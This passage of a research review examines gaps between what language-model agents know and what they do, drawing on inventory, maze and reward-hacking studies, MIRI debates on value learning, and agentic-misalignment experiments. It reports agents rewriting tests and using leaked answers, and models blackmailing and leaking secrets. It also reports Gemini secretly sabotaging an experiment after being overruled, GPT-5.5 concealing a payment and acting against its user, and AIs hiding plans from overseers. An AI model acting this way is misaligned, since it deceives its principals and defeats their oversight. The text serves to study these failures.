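Claude made the opposite mistake in the scenario where it scored 0.26. It identified the port congestion, but by week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks and still ordered nothing, citing the 104 units already in transit. Those units were held up by the congestion. The informed program kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared.

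Deb and Krishnan also found that, in scenarios with long port congestion, models ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks when they had correctly named a problem. This figure is a poor measure of failure to act because sea freight takes three weeks, so an empty shelf may be the result of an order placed before the problem began. Severe problems are also easier to notice and harder to manage. Claude ran out of stock in 34% of the weeks when it named a problem and 19% of the weeks when it missed one, and the other three models showed the same pattern.

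The costs are better evidence, and Deb and Krishnan conclude from them that the models fail mainly in acting, not in inferring. This may go too far, because some of the shortfall is probably a lack of knowledge that doesn't show up in the weekly explanations. A congested port has an 85% chance of staying congested from one week to the next, up to a limit, so congestion lasts about five weeks on average. The informed program has these probabilities, while the models received only a description in words. A model that correctly names the congestion but expects it to end next week will order the wrong amount even if it acts perfectly on that belief.

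### Beliefs and moves in a maze

Checking whether a model acts on its beliefs requires estimating both those beliefs and how much the model values each outcome. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, estimated both for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a small maze drawn in text. The agent had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it saw the whole maze before every move. They trained probes on the model's activations to read the agent's position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. They inferred what it valued from its moves.

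The belief-action gap is the value that the agent loses by not making the best move according to its own estimated beliefs:

gap = highest expected value of any move − expected value of the move it made

Suppose the probe gives an 80% probability that the agent is on square A and 20% that it is on square B. Moving up is worth 1 from A and 0 from B, and moving left is worth 0 from A and 1 from B. Moving up therefore has an expected value of 0.8 and moving left 0.2, so an agent that moves left has a gap of 0.6.

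Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first. However, on positions they had not been trained on, the probes identified the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. Reasoning seems to have led to better moves without improving the information about the model's position that the probes could read.

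The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the estimated values predicted the model's moves poorly. They were right 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among the four possible moves. The gap could therefore have shrunk partly because the later estimates described the model's preferences better.

Direct questions provide simpler evidence. In three cases, gpt-oss-20b correctly answered that a wall blocked a certain direction, yet moved in that direction. Okcu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often the failure occurs. A larger analysis repeatedly interrupted the model's reasoning and made it choose a move, to track its preference. In 161 instances, its preference changed from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of those, it answered all six questions about its situation correctly both before and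 after the change. Its preference usually settled about halfway through the reasoning, often after changing several times.

Okcu and colleagues then added to the model's reasoning a statement that its second choice was correct. The model switched to that move in every case where it had been less than 70% sure of its first choice, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% sure. Adding a neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases. But when they altered the model's activations using a direction associated with a particular move, the model made that move only 3.6% of the time, no more than with a random alteration.

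So written reasoning strongly affected this model's actions, which seems to conflict with Gemma's tendency to calculate one button and press another. But the two cases involve different models and different kinds of text. The added sentence named a move, whereas with a list of UCB scores the model still has to pick the highest and press that button.

Okcu and colleagues caution that their measurements do not identify the cause of any particular failure. The model may not use the information that the probes found. Their alterations failed, but that does not prove this, because they may have altered the wrong activations or altered them in the wrong way.

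### How much of the gap training could close

A gap between what an agent knows and what it does is a matter of skill if better training, more information or more time to reason would close it. Nearly all of the gap in the button task is of this kind. When Schmied and colleagues made the models try every button once at the start, the largest version of Gemma almost matched the UCB algorithm. It could use the payouts well once it had seen them, but it tried too few buttons on its own.

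They also trained a model to copy 32,000 games played by the algorithm, and its results became comparable to the algorithm's. Copying only the presses worked as well as copying both the presses and the calculations. In this task, then, being able to explain the right action is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to take it.

Other tasks show similar gains. In noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random, reinforcement learning raised the smallest Gemma model's average score from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1. When Ahn and colleagues replaced an older language model in SayCan with PaLM, the robot carried out 74% of instructions, up from 61%, although its physical skills stayed the same.

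STOCKTAKE involved no training, so it gives only indirect evidence. GPT-5.4 named no more problems than Claude and only slightly more than Grok and DeepSeek, but it achieved 62% of the informed program's savings over the simple rule. Much of what the weaker models lacked is therefore a skill that GPT-5.4 already has. GPT-5.4 may have missed the other 38% because it made poor decisions or because it didn't know how long the problems would last, and the study cannot separate these causes. In the maze, reasoning alone reduced the measured gap by 43%, or by 37% in positions that were new to the probes, but both figures are rough because the estimates of value were weak.

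Much of the gap in each of the three tasks seems to come from a lack of skill, though no single percentage covers them all. It is less clear how far training on one task would help with another, since Schmied and colleagues tested their trained models on the kinds of game the models had practised. Training was also helped by a score that measured exactly what the experimenters wanted, which may not be available elsewhere. If the score rewards an act that people do not want, an agent may keep doing it however well it recognises their wishes, and more training towards that score could make the problem worse.

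## Does knowing what people want mean aiming for it?

A skilled manager might run a shop badly because a rival is paying him to. His aim differs from the owner's, so more skill would only let him do more damage. An AI system could likewise know exactly what people want and act against it because it has a different aim. Writers on AI risk say that a system cares about a result if it chooses actions because they lead to that result, whether or not it has feelings. Long before GPT-3, they were arguing about whether a machine that knew what people wanted would also care about it.

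### The mother in the burning building

Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), describes someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is inside a burning building. He owns an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also make a reset more likely after some outcomes than after others. If heads causes a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin ends up showing tails with odds of 99 to 1. In general, if outcome i has an ordinary probability pᵢ and a reset probability rᵢ, the device gives it the probability

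qᵢ = pᵢ(1 − rᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − rⱼ)

The Outcome Pump doesn't take instructions in English. The user selects his mother's body with the help of a photograph, and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and hurls her shattered body into the sky. Some invented numbers show how this could happen:

| What happens to her | Distance from centre | Ordinary chance | Chance of no reset | Product |
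|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 5 m | nearly 1 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| A passer-by carries her out | 30 m | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² |
| The gas main explodes | 200 m | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ |

An explosion is normally a thousand times less likely than a rescue, but the device makes it a thousand times more likely because an explosion would move her much farther.

The Outcome Pump also has a regret button, and pressing it almost always causes a reset. But the button only rules out outcomes in which the user presses it, and a falling beam kills him before he can. If he had forbidden explosions, his mother might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. He would also want her not to be burned or terrified. He might accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a neighbour. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A human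 rescuer doesn't need these conditions spelled out, because he shares the values behind the request and would never think of blowing up the building.

Yudkowsky uses "the complexity of human values" to mean the length of the shortest description of all the judgements a person would make. That description is finite because the brain is finite, but it may be very long. The people who tried to program common sense by hand had a similar problem with facts, though a missing fact often just left their programs without an answer. A missing value is more dangerous here because the device favours extreme outcomes, and an outcome that is extreme in one respect is often terrible in another that the user forgot to mention.

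### Knowing without caring

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of highly intelligent machines. Rob Bensinger, who works in communications there, applied the idea to AI in a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. He imagined programmers who give a simple AI a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, before the AI grows into a far more intelligent one. A standard description of such a system is that it takes the action with the highest score, where

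score(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

All of the system's knowledge, including what people want and how they will react, goes into the probabilities P. The system's goals are in the utility function U. Learning more about people improves P but does not change U.

Suppose a system's utility function U counts paperclips. One plan makes a thousand paperclips and harms nobody. Another makes a million but wrecks a town, and the system expects people to stop it 30% of the time, so its expected score is 700,000. If hiding the plan reduces that risk to 5%, the expected score rises to 950,000. The system's knowledge that people would hate the plan affects its choice only by giving it a reason to hide what it is doing.

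Bensinger argues that telling a machine to adopt human values once it is clever enough to understand them could fail, because programmers would have to code that instruction before the machine could understand it, and any mistake in how they wrote it would become part of the goal. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*, stresses that Bensinger's genie pursues exactly the goal it received, regardless of what the programmers meant.

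MIRI's paper *The Value Learning Problem*, which Bensinger later quoted in defence of this view, compares the machine to people who use contraception. They know that evolution "designed" sex for reproduction, but knowing this gives them no reason to want more children. The comparison is good evidence that an intelligent being can understand the process that shaped it without sharing that process's "goal", but much weaker evidence about how often this will happen with AI, because developers can examine their results and adjust their methods, and evolution could not.

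### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued that the machine in these stories makes no sense. It knows that its programmers wrote its goal badly, that they meant something else and that its plan would be catastrophic by their standards, yet it goes ahead. Loosemore called the assumption behind them the "doctrine of logical infallibility", because the machine treats the results of its own planning as beyond question. He argued that a machine would have to be good at noticing when its conclusions clash with the evidence to become dangerous, because otherwise it would behave foolishly throughout its development and never learn enough to outwit people.

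One critic replied that this confuses a mistaken belief with an unwanted goal. Evidence can correct a machine that wrongly believes its programmers wanted the plan, but a machine that knows they did not want it has no such belief to correct. It will stop buying wire if it learns that wire is useless for making paperclips, because it bought the wire only to make them. But no evidence can show it that making paperclips is the wrong goal, because a utility function is not a claim about the world.

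This seems logically right, and the contraception example shows that such a mind is coherent. But the critic also thought that Bensinger had described one design, in which a fixed goal is kept separate from the machine's knowledge, and had not shown that advanced AI was likely to have it. Loosemore accepted that some planning methods would produce the behaviour in the stories, but he expected developers to abandon them. He favoured machines governed by many constraints rather than a single supreme goal. The remaining disagreement was largely about which kinds of machine could become highly intelligent.

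Loosemore's argument about development works best for goals that cause visible trouble early. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can do this only by pleasing him in ordinary ways. Later it discovers that it could put electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain. Such a machine would behave sensibly throughout its development, so its developers would have no reason to abandon the design.

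### Asking a simulated person

Soon after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, a contributor to an online forum argued that it showed how to avoid such disasters. GPT-3 was already good at imitating how people write, so a later model could probably imitate how they judge. Before each action, a machine could consult one or more simulated people and drop any plan they rejected. The contributor's example was to ask whether Jean-Luc Picard, the starship captain in *Star Trek*, would approve of turning everything into paperclips. The method might not find the best plan, but it would rule out the terrible ones without anyone having to write down a complete theory of ethics.

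The only person who replied objected that researchers lacked a precise way to make a machine willing to act on human preferences, and that a machine's inability to model those preferences had never been the problem. The person quoted the phrase about the genie that knows but doesn't care, but agreed, with some reservations, that good language models might help with other safety methods.

The reply doesn't fully answer the proposal. If the poll can block any plan, the part of the machine that makes the plans need not care about people. But the poll has to work even when that part searches for plans that will pass. Suppose the simulated person wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and the machine keeps submitting new harmful plans until one passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n plans gets through is

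1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is 0.1% for a single plan, 63% for 1,000 plans and over 99% for 5,000. A machine that can predict the simulated person's mistakes needs far fewer attempts. The proposal is therefore much safer if the planner also tries to find plans that people would like. According to the reply, this willingness was missing.

### Barnett's argument

By 2023, GPT-4 could discuss moral questions far more reliably than GPT-3 had, and Barnett argued that it had solved much of a problem that MIRI's writers had expected to be hard. His argument depends on separating three abilities that are easy to confuse:

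| Ability | In the burning building | What Barnett says about GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding human values | The machine can predict that the user would hate an explosion | It has this, but MIRI never said that AI would lack it |
| Providing a usable function for them | The user can describe any outcome and get a reliable verdict | It is close to the standard of an ordinary person, at least in text |
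| Caring about them | The machine chooses a plan because the user would want the result | He makes no claim |

Value identification is the problem of obtaining a usable function that tells good outcomes from bad roughly as people would. Understanding is not enough, because a machine that understands people's values might lie about them or refuse to answer. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

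1. MIRI's writers considered value identification hard in itself, apart from the difficulty of making a machine care.
2. Their main reason was that human values are complex, so anyone who writes them out by hand will leave something out.
3. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person, and it gives its verdict when people ask.
4. The judgement of an ordinary person is good enough to avoid catastrophe.
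5. MIRI's writers should therefore conclude that value identification is easier than they thought, and expect the whole problem of alignment to be somewhat easier too.

Barnett supports the historical premise with a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI about the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic for a fictional portrayal of AI, and said Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. That sounds like a worry about specifying the goal. On the other side, Bensinger quotes the abstract of *The Value Learning Problem*, which warns that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". The two passages are compatible, because MIRI could have worried about both problems, and Barnett says it did.

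Many readers took Barnett to be claiming that MIRI had expected AI not to understand human values. He denied this several times in the essay, but a year later he conceded that his language had been careless and agreed with a commenter, Seth Herd, that the essay was "important but not well executed". In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his own essay saying that people were misrepresenting it in the same way. He wrote that the Outcome Pump story is about the complexity of what an AI would have to want and has nothing to do with what an AI could predict.

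A later review of Barnett's essay explains what had changed. In 2007, it seemed that only a superintelligence could express human values as a usable function, and a superintelligence without those values would kill everyone before anyone could use the function. Language models provided an approximate version first, and they were too weak to kill everyone. This changes the prospects for alignment, whatever anyone predicted, because researchers can use the function while they work on the harder problem of making a machine pursue those values.

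### Predicting and preferring

Yudkowsky replied in 2023 that he had always expected a superintelligence to be good at predicting human approval, and that the hard part was shaping what it preferred. On his view, the complexity of human values matters because someone has to get all of that detail into the machine's preferences by a method that is already unreliable. GPT-4 can predict people's judgements without having that detail in its preferences.

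Barnett answers that a usable function makes the target simpler. Developers would not have to put all of human morality into a machine's preferences, because they could give it a very short instruction to maximise whatever the function rates highly.

Something complex can have a short label. Copying out a book may take millions of bits, but 20 bits are enough to pick one book out of a library of a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. If a model already has a concept of what people want, a goal might likewise need only a short pointer to that concept. One participant in the discussion said that what matters is therefore how complex the goal is given everything the model already represents.

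But "what people want", "what people say they want" and "what gets a high rating from people" may all be equally easy to specify using concepts the model already has. In most training examples, pursuing any of the three would lead to the same action, so good performance in training is weak evidence of which one the model has learned to pursue. The difference would show only in unusual cases, such as when the model could get a high rating by deceiving the person who gives it.

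Another participant compared Barnett's instruction with an equally short one, to phone a random number and ask whoever answers what is good. The stranger probably has decent values, yet nobody thinks telephones made alignment easier. The comparison shows that access to a good judge is not enough, but it leaves out that developers can consult a model millions of times during training, or before every step an agent takes. That could help a great deal if the obstacle is the cost of human supervision, but not if the machine isn't trying to follow the advice.

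Yudkowsky also objected that nobody can connect a function to a machine directly. The function has to exist as something physical, such as a person pressing a button or a program running on a computer, and the machine may find a way to control it. It might drug the person who gives the verdict. Barnett was more hopeful that the supervisors could stay in control. He argued that checking an answer is usually easier than producing it, and that people could use less autonomous AI tools to help them check. The Outcome Pump gives some support to both. Anyone could see at once that the explosion was a bad outcome, but the user never got to press the button he had for saying so.

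People also disagree about how much the complexity of values contributes to the danger. One defender of the MIRI view argued that if developers cannot steer a machine towards chosen values, it is unlikely to acquire complex ones by accident. The reply was that it would be unlikely to acquire simple ones either. If a goal takes N bits to specify and the machine gets N bits at random, the chance of a match is 2⁻ᴺ, or about one in a trillion for a goal of only 40 bits. Complexity therefore hardly matters if developers have no control over the machine's goal. It matters most if they have a little control, so the dispute is partly about how precisely training can shape what a machine aims for.

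### How good must the function be?

Soares raised a different objection, to the premise that ordinary judgement is good enough. He wrote that it is easy to know what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, and that a model's ability to answer such questions is little evidence about the hard part, which is finding a goal that stays good when a very powerful machine pursues it as far as it can. In the Outcome Pump story, distance from the building is a good measure of safety among the outcomes the user has in mind, but a bad one among all those the device could produce. A model's moral judgement could fail in the same way, with errors that rarely matter in conversation but matter a great deal when a machine uses that judgement to search for the outcome it rates highest.

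Barnett replied that GPT-4 is nearly as capable as ordinary people in this respect. Soares did not dispute that, but he thought that people cannot do it either, at least not directly and in a form that a superintelligence could use. He thought careful people could do it indirectly, by designing a machine to find out what they would want after much more thought. He did not trust an AI's imitation of a person to serve the same purpose, because small flaws in the imitation could grow into large differences over long reflection.

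Part of this disagreement arises because "human values" can mean either people's present judgements, which anyone can collect by asking them, or the judgements people would reach if they knew more and had thought much longer. Yudkowsky calls an idealised target of the second kind coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4 is good evidence that a model can learn present judgements from text, but much weaker evidence about idealised ones, which people have not yet made and so cannot have written down. Even present judgements don't form a single function, since people disagreed about many of the supposedly common-sense statements that Nguyen and colleagues collected.

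Barnett thinks avoiding catastrophe does not require idealised values. He pointed out that Yudkowsky recommended starting with an AI that performs limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, for which ordinary judgement may be enough. Barnett's essay also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he calls the problem difficult because present techniques are not on course to meet even the demand that an AI not kill literally everyone "with probability roughly 1", not because perfect values are hard to achieve.

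That quotation supports Barnett on the standard of judgement, since almost anybody can tell that killing everyone is bad. But it also implies a limit to what a better function could achieve. If developers cannot reliably get a machine to respect even that simple prohibition, a more detailed account of human values would not fix the problem. Soares estimated that choosing a goal worth pursuing is less than a fifth of the problem. If he is right, even a complete solution to value identification would leave most of it unsolved.

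### Do current models only predict?

The reply about prediction and preference assumes that GPT-4 predicts people's wishes without preferring to fulfil them. One participant asked how anybody knew this. Training a model to predict text doesn't determine what it computes, and further training as an assistant changes its behaviour considerably. If developers can reliably make an assistant less inclined to flatter users, for example, that is some evidence that they can influence what it aims for.

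Another participant, Max H, answered that a language model only gives probabilities for the next token. He argued that a programmer decides what to do with them, so any agency belongs to the larger system that runs the model repeatedly. But knowing what kind of output a system produces is not enough to determine what it aims for. A chess program only outputs moves, and people can still usefully say that it is trying to win. Max H presented his view as scepticism and did not claim to have shown that models lack preferences. Neither side had direct evidence of what determined GPT-4's choices.

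In a chat assistant, predicting a wish and fulfilling it can be almost the same act. If a user asks for a polite letter to a landlord, the assistant's prediction of what a helpful assistant would write is itself the letter. One participant suggested that the distinction between the two was unclear for GPT-4, and that it may not be sharp in people either, who seem to acquire many of their values partly by learning what others expect. The distinction is clearer for an agent that can do more than write answers. Such an agent might correctly predict that its user would object to a file being deleted, and still delete it.

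Barnett relied mainly on behaviour. He wrote that around 2015, many people on the LessWrong forum expected a general AI to pursue a flawed goal rigidly to its extreme. Language models usually do what the user meant. If a user asks an assistant to get his mother out of a burning building, it will tell him to call the fire brigade. The car-wash mistakes are a partial exception, since the assistants satisfied the stated preference for a short walk but defeated the purpose of the trip. But these are errors of attention that usually disappear when the user asks about the car, and they differ greatly from the behaviour of a machine that pursues the wrong goal and resists correction.

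One critic accepted that models behave well but denied that this was news. Bostrom had predicted that AI systems would seem safer as they became more capable, until they were powerful enough to do better by turning against people. He called this change a "treacherous turn". Barnett answered that the prediction applied to machines that were only pretending to cooperate, and that present models did not appear to be pretending. The critic replied that the machine in Bostrom's story about the sponsor isn't pretending at first, and that the trouble comes when its goal leads it to do something new.

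The two sides could therefore agree about what GPT-4 does and still draw different conclusions. Suppose someone gives a 25% probability to alignment being easy, and thinks that a model like GPT-4 would behave well 95% of the time if it is. If alignment is hard, the expected amount of good behaviour depends on the theory. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Chance of good behaviour if alignment is hard | Probability that alignment is easy, after seeing good behaviour |
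|---|---|
| 30%, if rigid literalism should appear early | 51% |
| 80%, if weak systems should mostly obey anyway | 28% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why what people wrote in 2007 or 2015 still matters. Someone who expected systems like GPT-4 to make literal-minded blunders should change their mind a good deal when the blunders don't appear, but someone who expected AI to obey until it became much more powerful has little reason to. The critic did accept one hopeful point, that models had gained broad knowledge before they became capable agents, which gave researchers more time to study them.

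Another participant was willing to say that current models care about people's preferences, but thought the real question was whether more powerful models would care robustly. That would mean having no competing aims, applying the aim correctly in new situations and keeping it under much stronger optimisation. This is more useful than asking only whether models "care", because each part gives researchers something to look for. For instance, the participant would have been more optimistic if developers could stop users from tricking models into breaking their rules without adding separate filters.

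### Which premises evidence could test

Experiments can test whether a model judges outcomes as well as an ordinary person, but they can't settle whether MIRI's writers thought value identification was hard, which is a question about old texts. Researchers would need new cases in matched pairs, like those Li and colleagues built, because otherwise a model could do well by objecting to everything. They would also need to vary the wording, since GPT-5.4's accuracy as a grader in the same study depended heavily on its instructions. A model whose judgments depend that much on wording is not yet a reliable judge of outcomes, even if it has the relevant knowledge.

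A test of whether a model's ordinary judgement is good enough would have to include a search for plans that the model rates highly. Experimenters could have another system run the search, then ask people to rate the plans it finds. If people's ratings kept rising along with the model's, the model's judgement would be holding up against a search of that strength, but if they fell while the model's rose, the search would be finding the model's mistakes. Even after a good result, a much stronger search might still find mistakes, which was Soares's concern.

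Idealised values are harder to test, because nobody has the correct answers. When Barnett asked for a specific prediction, Soares said he did not expect upcoming models, if trained only on text from before 1990, to invent an idea like coherent extrapolated volition when asked what superintelligent machines should do. He considered this only loosely related to the ability he had in mind, so a success would have been modest evidence against his view.

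Bensinger accepted that the GPT models had surprised MIRI more than many other paths to advanced AI would have. He said he would be much more optimistic if there were a way to use that surprise "to take a big bite out of the central problem", by which he meant machines that understand what people want but have the wrong goals. An experimenter can look for a small version of this problem in a current model by asking the model whether its users would want it to do something, then giving it a task in which doing that would raise its score.

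## What do models do when they can tell that an act is wrong?

Reward hacking is scoring well on a task in a way that the person who set the task did not want. For example, an agent that has to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. It may have misunderstood the programmer, which would be an error of skill, or it may have understood and rewritten the tests anyway. An experimenter who wants to distinguish these cases has to record what the agent recognises as well as what it does.

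In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. According to *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), METR found that leading models sometimes altered the software that was scoring them, and that telling models not to cheat helped only in narrow settings. Prasad, Anto and colleagues then built tasks with an optional shortcut and looked at whether agents noticed it and whether they took it.

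### Taking a shortcut despite a warning

Each agent wrote a program to predict a result from a table of 50 measurements. The agent could check the program's score on a public test set any number of times. The researchers later scored the final program on hidden data, where the shortcut did not work.

In one task, the rows came from a number of sources, such as different devices. The result for a row from source e was

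y = (the part that the measurements predict) + bₑ + noise

where bₑ is a fixed amount peculiar to that source. Suppose one device always reads 5 units too high. An honest program cannot work this out from the measurements, but the same devices appear in the training data and the public test set, so a program can look up the device's earlier results and copy them. This improves the public score and is useless for the new devices in the hidden data. The second task planted near-copies of the test rows in the training data. In the third, the right answers were coin tosses, so no honest program could reliably beat 50%.

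Half the runs used a prompt that warned against such shortcuts. Two language models judged whether each final program was a reward hack:

| Agent | Reward hacks without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
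| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All seven | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Kimi's rate is low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. The first column is hard to interpret for every agent. The agents were told that the goal was simply to get the best score, and looking up a device's past results is a sensible method if the same devices will turn up again. The judges were also told to count programs that had picked up a shortcut through ordinary optimisation, without any intention to cheat. The second column is better evidence because the prompt there named the kinds of shortcut to avoid.

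Another language model checked the runs that both judges had classed as reward hacks for signs that the agent was aware of the shortcut. For six of the seven agents, it found such signs in at least 88% of these runs. An agent can be aware of a shortcut without recognising that it is unwelcome, however. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its reward hacks and questioned its validity in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the shortcut in 34.7% of its reward hacks and submitted the program anyway. Runs in which an agent did this, a minority even for Claude, are the study's clearest cases of a knowing-doing gap.

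Prasad and colleagues also made agents label each experiment as valid or invalid, with a short reason, as they logged it. The agents cheated about as often with this requirement as without it. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, 40 of 71 were reward hacks with the requirement and 35 of 63 without it.

The counts leave out some clear rule-breaking. The instructions allowed agents to use the answers in the public test set only through the scoring program. In the coin-toss task, agents often read those answers anyway and used them to choose between candidate programs. The judges did not count this if the final program did not use the leaked answers and did no better than chance on the hidden data.

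### What an admission can show

A person who knows a rule can still break it by accident. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives the example of a child playing Tower of Hanoi who knows that a larger disc may never rest on a smaller one but puts one there by mistake. It also offers two reasons to think that language models break the rules of games deliberately. Some models acknowledge the rules in their written reasoning and dismiss the legitimate moves before they cheat, and a model that has cheated once in a game almost always does so again.

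A model's written reasoning is better evidence than its repeated cheating, although the published examples don't show how common such reasoning is. The smallest model in Schmied and colleagues' button task tended to repeat its most frequent press, and a model might likewise repeat a cheat simply because the earlier one is now part of the text it is continuing.

Even when a model calls its act cheating, that label may not reveal why it cheated. In an example from *Breaking Bad* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B had failed 23 times at a programming problem. It reasoned that it had to produce a solution but could not, so it wrote "I might cheat" and considered calling a function it was not supposed to use. The word "cheat" suggests that the model recognised the limit, but it also gave its repeated failure as the reason for crossing it.

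The researchers tested whether a sense of failure contributes to such decisions. Without using examples of cheating, they found a direction in the activations of another model, Qwen3.6-27B, that tracks how badly a task is going. They then gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Activation along this direction rose over the ten turns before the model cheated, peaked just afterwards and then dropped sharply. The model cheated more often when they added the direction to its activations and less often when they subtracted it. With a moderate subtraction, the model still identified the tests as impossible but kept trying honest fixes for longer. A stronger subtraction stopped the cheating, but only because the model no longer detected its own failures.

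So this signal for failure helps cause the cheating, at least in Qwen. A probe alone could not have shown this. The result suggests that a model can correctly label an act as cheating while something else drives its decision. But the researchers changed the signal for failure, not the model's judgement that cheating is wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how much that judgement restrained the model.

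### Harmful acts in invented workplaces

In 2025, Aengus Lynch and other researchers working with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested whether agents would go beyond cheating on programming tests and do direct harm. They gave models from several developers control of email in an invented company, with access to sensitive information and a harmless business goal. Then they created a conflict, for instance by changing the company's direction so that it clashed with the model's goal. Some models from every developer responded with acts such as blackmailing officials or leaking secrets to competitors. The researchers called this agentic misalignment. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) cites blackmail rates of up to 96%.

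*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats this as a moral form of the knowing-doing gap, because the same models do well on ordinary tests of safety and judgement. The comparison is suggestive, but the situations differ. A model that says blackmail is wrong in a questionnaire may not have applied that judgement when it wrote the email.

Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Cooper and Velásquez ran two of the scenarios again in 2026, and none of the 48 runs ended in the harmful act, though the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The scenarios had also been public for a year, so newer models may have learned to recognise them, and Cooper and Velásquez call for harder, less familiar ones. They wanted to learn whether better moral reasoning improves conduct, using a prompt that makes a model name everyone affected, trace the consequences and state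 what is uncertain before it decides. On everyday dilemmas, the prompt cut the share of answers that named at most one affected party from 15–31% to about 1% or less. But no run ended in harm with or without the prompt, so the experiment could not show whether the fuller reasoning changed what the models did.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents new scenarios, including one in which an agent working on a fictional research project at an AI company objects to an experiment because of its effects on the model under study. The project lead overrules the agent and restricts its right to post objections. In the run described most fully, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it openly cancelled the job running the experiment, the team would notice and restart it. Gemini instead secretly altered the job so that the experiment had no effect, and reported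 success. When the project lead asked direct questions, it admitted what it had done and wrote, "I actively hid my actions to avoid detection".

The admission is weaker evidence than the reasoning before the act. A model asked pointed questions may produce a plausible confession regardless of what had guided its behavior. The earlier reasoning, however, included whether the team would notice and led directly to the choice of a hidden method. Lynch and colleagues still treat such reasoning cautiously, because it may not accurately describe what determined the act.

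Twelve models each went through this scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised backup in one run. The other ten models hid nothing in 200 runs, but many of them interfered openly. In 13 of its 20 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 blocked the job or changed it without permission, then told the team.

In these runs, the models' moral judgement did govern what they did: they judged the experiment to be wrong and acted to stop it. Gemini overrode its instructions and the ordinary rule against deceiving colleagues. Strengthening the link between a model's moral judgement and its conduct could therefore make some of this behaviour more common, unless the model also judges correctly when it has the right to intervene.

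In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asked GPT-5.5 to tell investors how much money they would get back, using a figure that his lawyer had not approved. In one run, the agent sent the notices. It then drafted a reply to a worried investor that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder, and removed the payment from a company record. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board's minutes. It never wrote that it was helping to hide a fraud.

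In a second run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 refused to send the notice because the figure would understate what the investors were owed. This shows that GPT-5.5 can recognise the problem, but does not prove that it did so in the first run. In a third run, it uncovered the founder's scheme and warned the investors without his knowledge, after he had told it to stop.

### Were the models playing a part?

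Nobody lost money or a job in these experiments, and the models may have realised that. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the situation might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs of the research scenario, while no model from another developer did so in more than two. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. This difference is far too small to show that suspicion caused the secrecy, but suspicion could still have caused it, because a model can suspect a test without writing so.

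A model that suspects a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use because it believes it is being watched, or worse because it believes nothing is real. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model did not mention a test, which reduces this problem a little. They also searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour, and refined this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The counts therefore show that the behaviour recurs in this scenario, but they can't be used to rank the models or estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

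*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) proposes that role-play explains much of the original result. On this account, Claude 4 took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and continued it with what an AI in such a story would do. The same explanation fits GPT-3's fatal glass of grape juice, and for Claude it has some experimental support. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had another name, as if it no longer had to play the character it had learned. In another experiment, the researchers trained a base model on invented stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories concerned blackmail, but after the usual training as an assistant, the model took fewer harmful acts. Training on a larger set, which added documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

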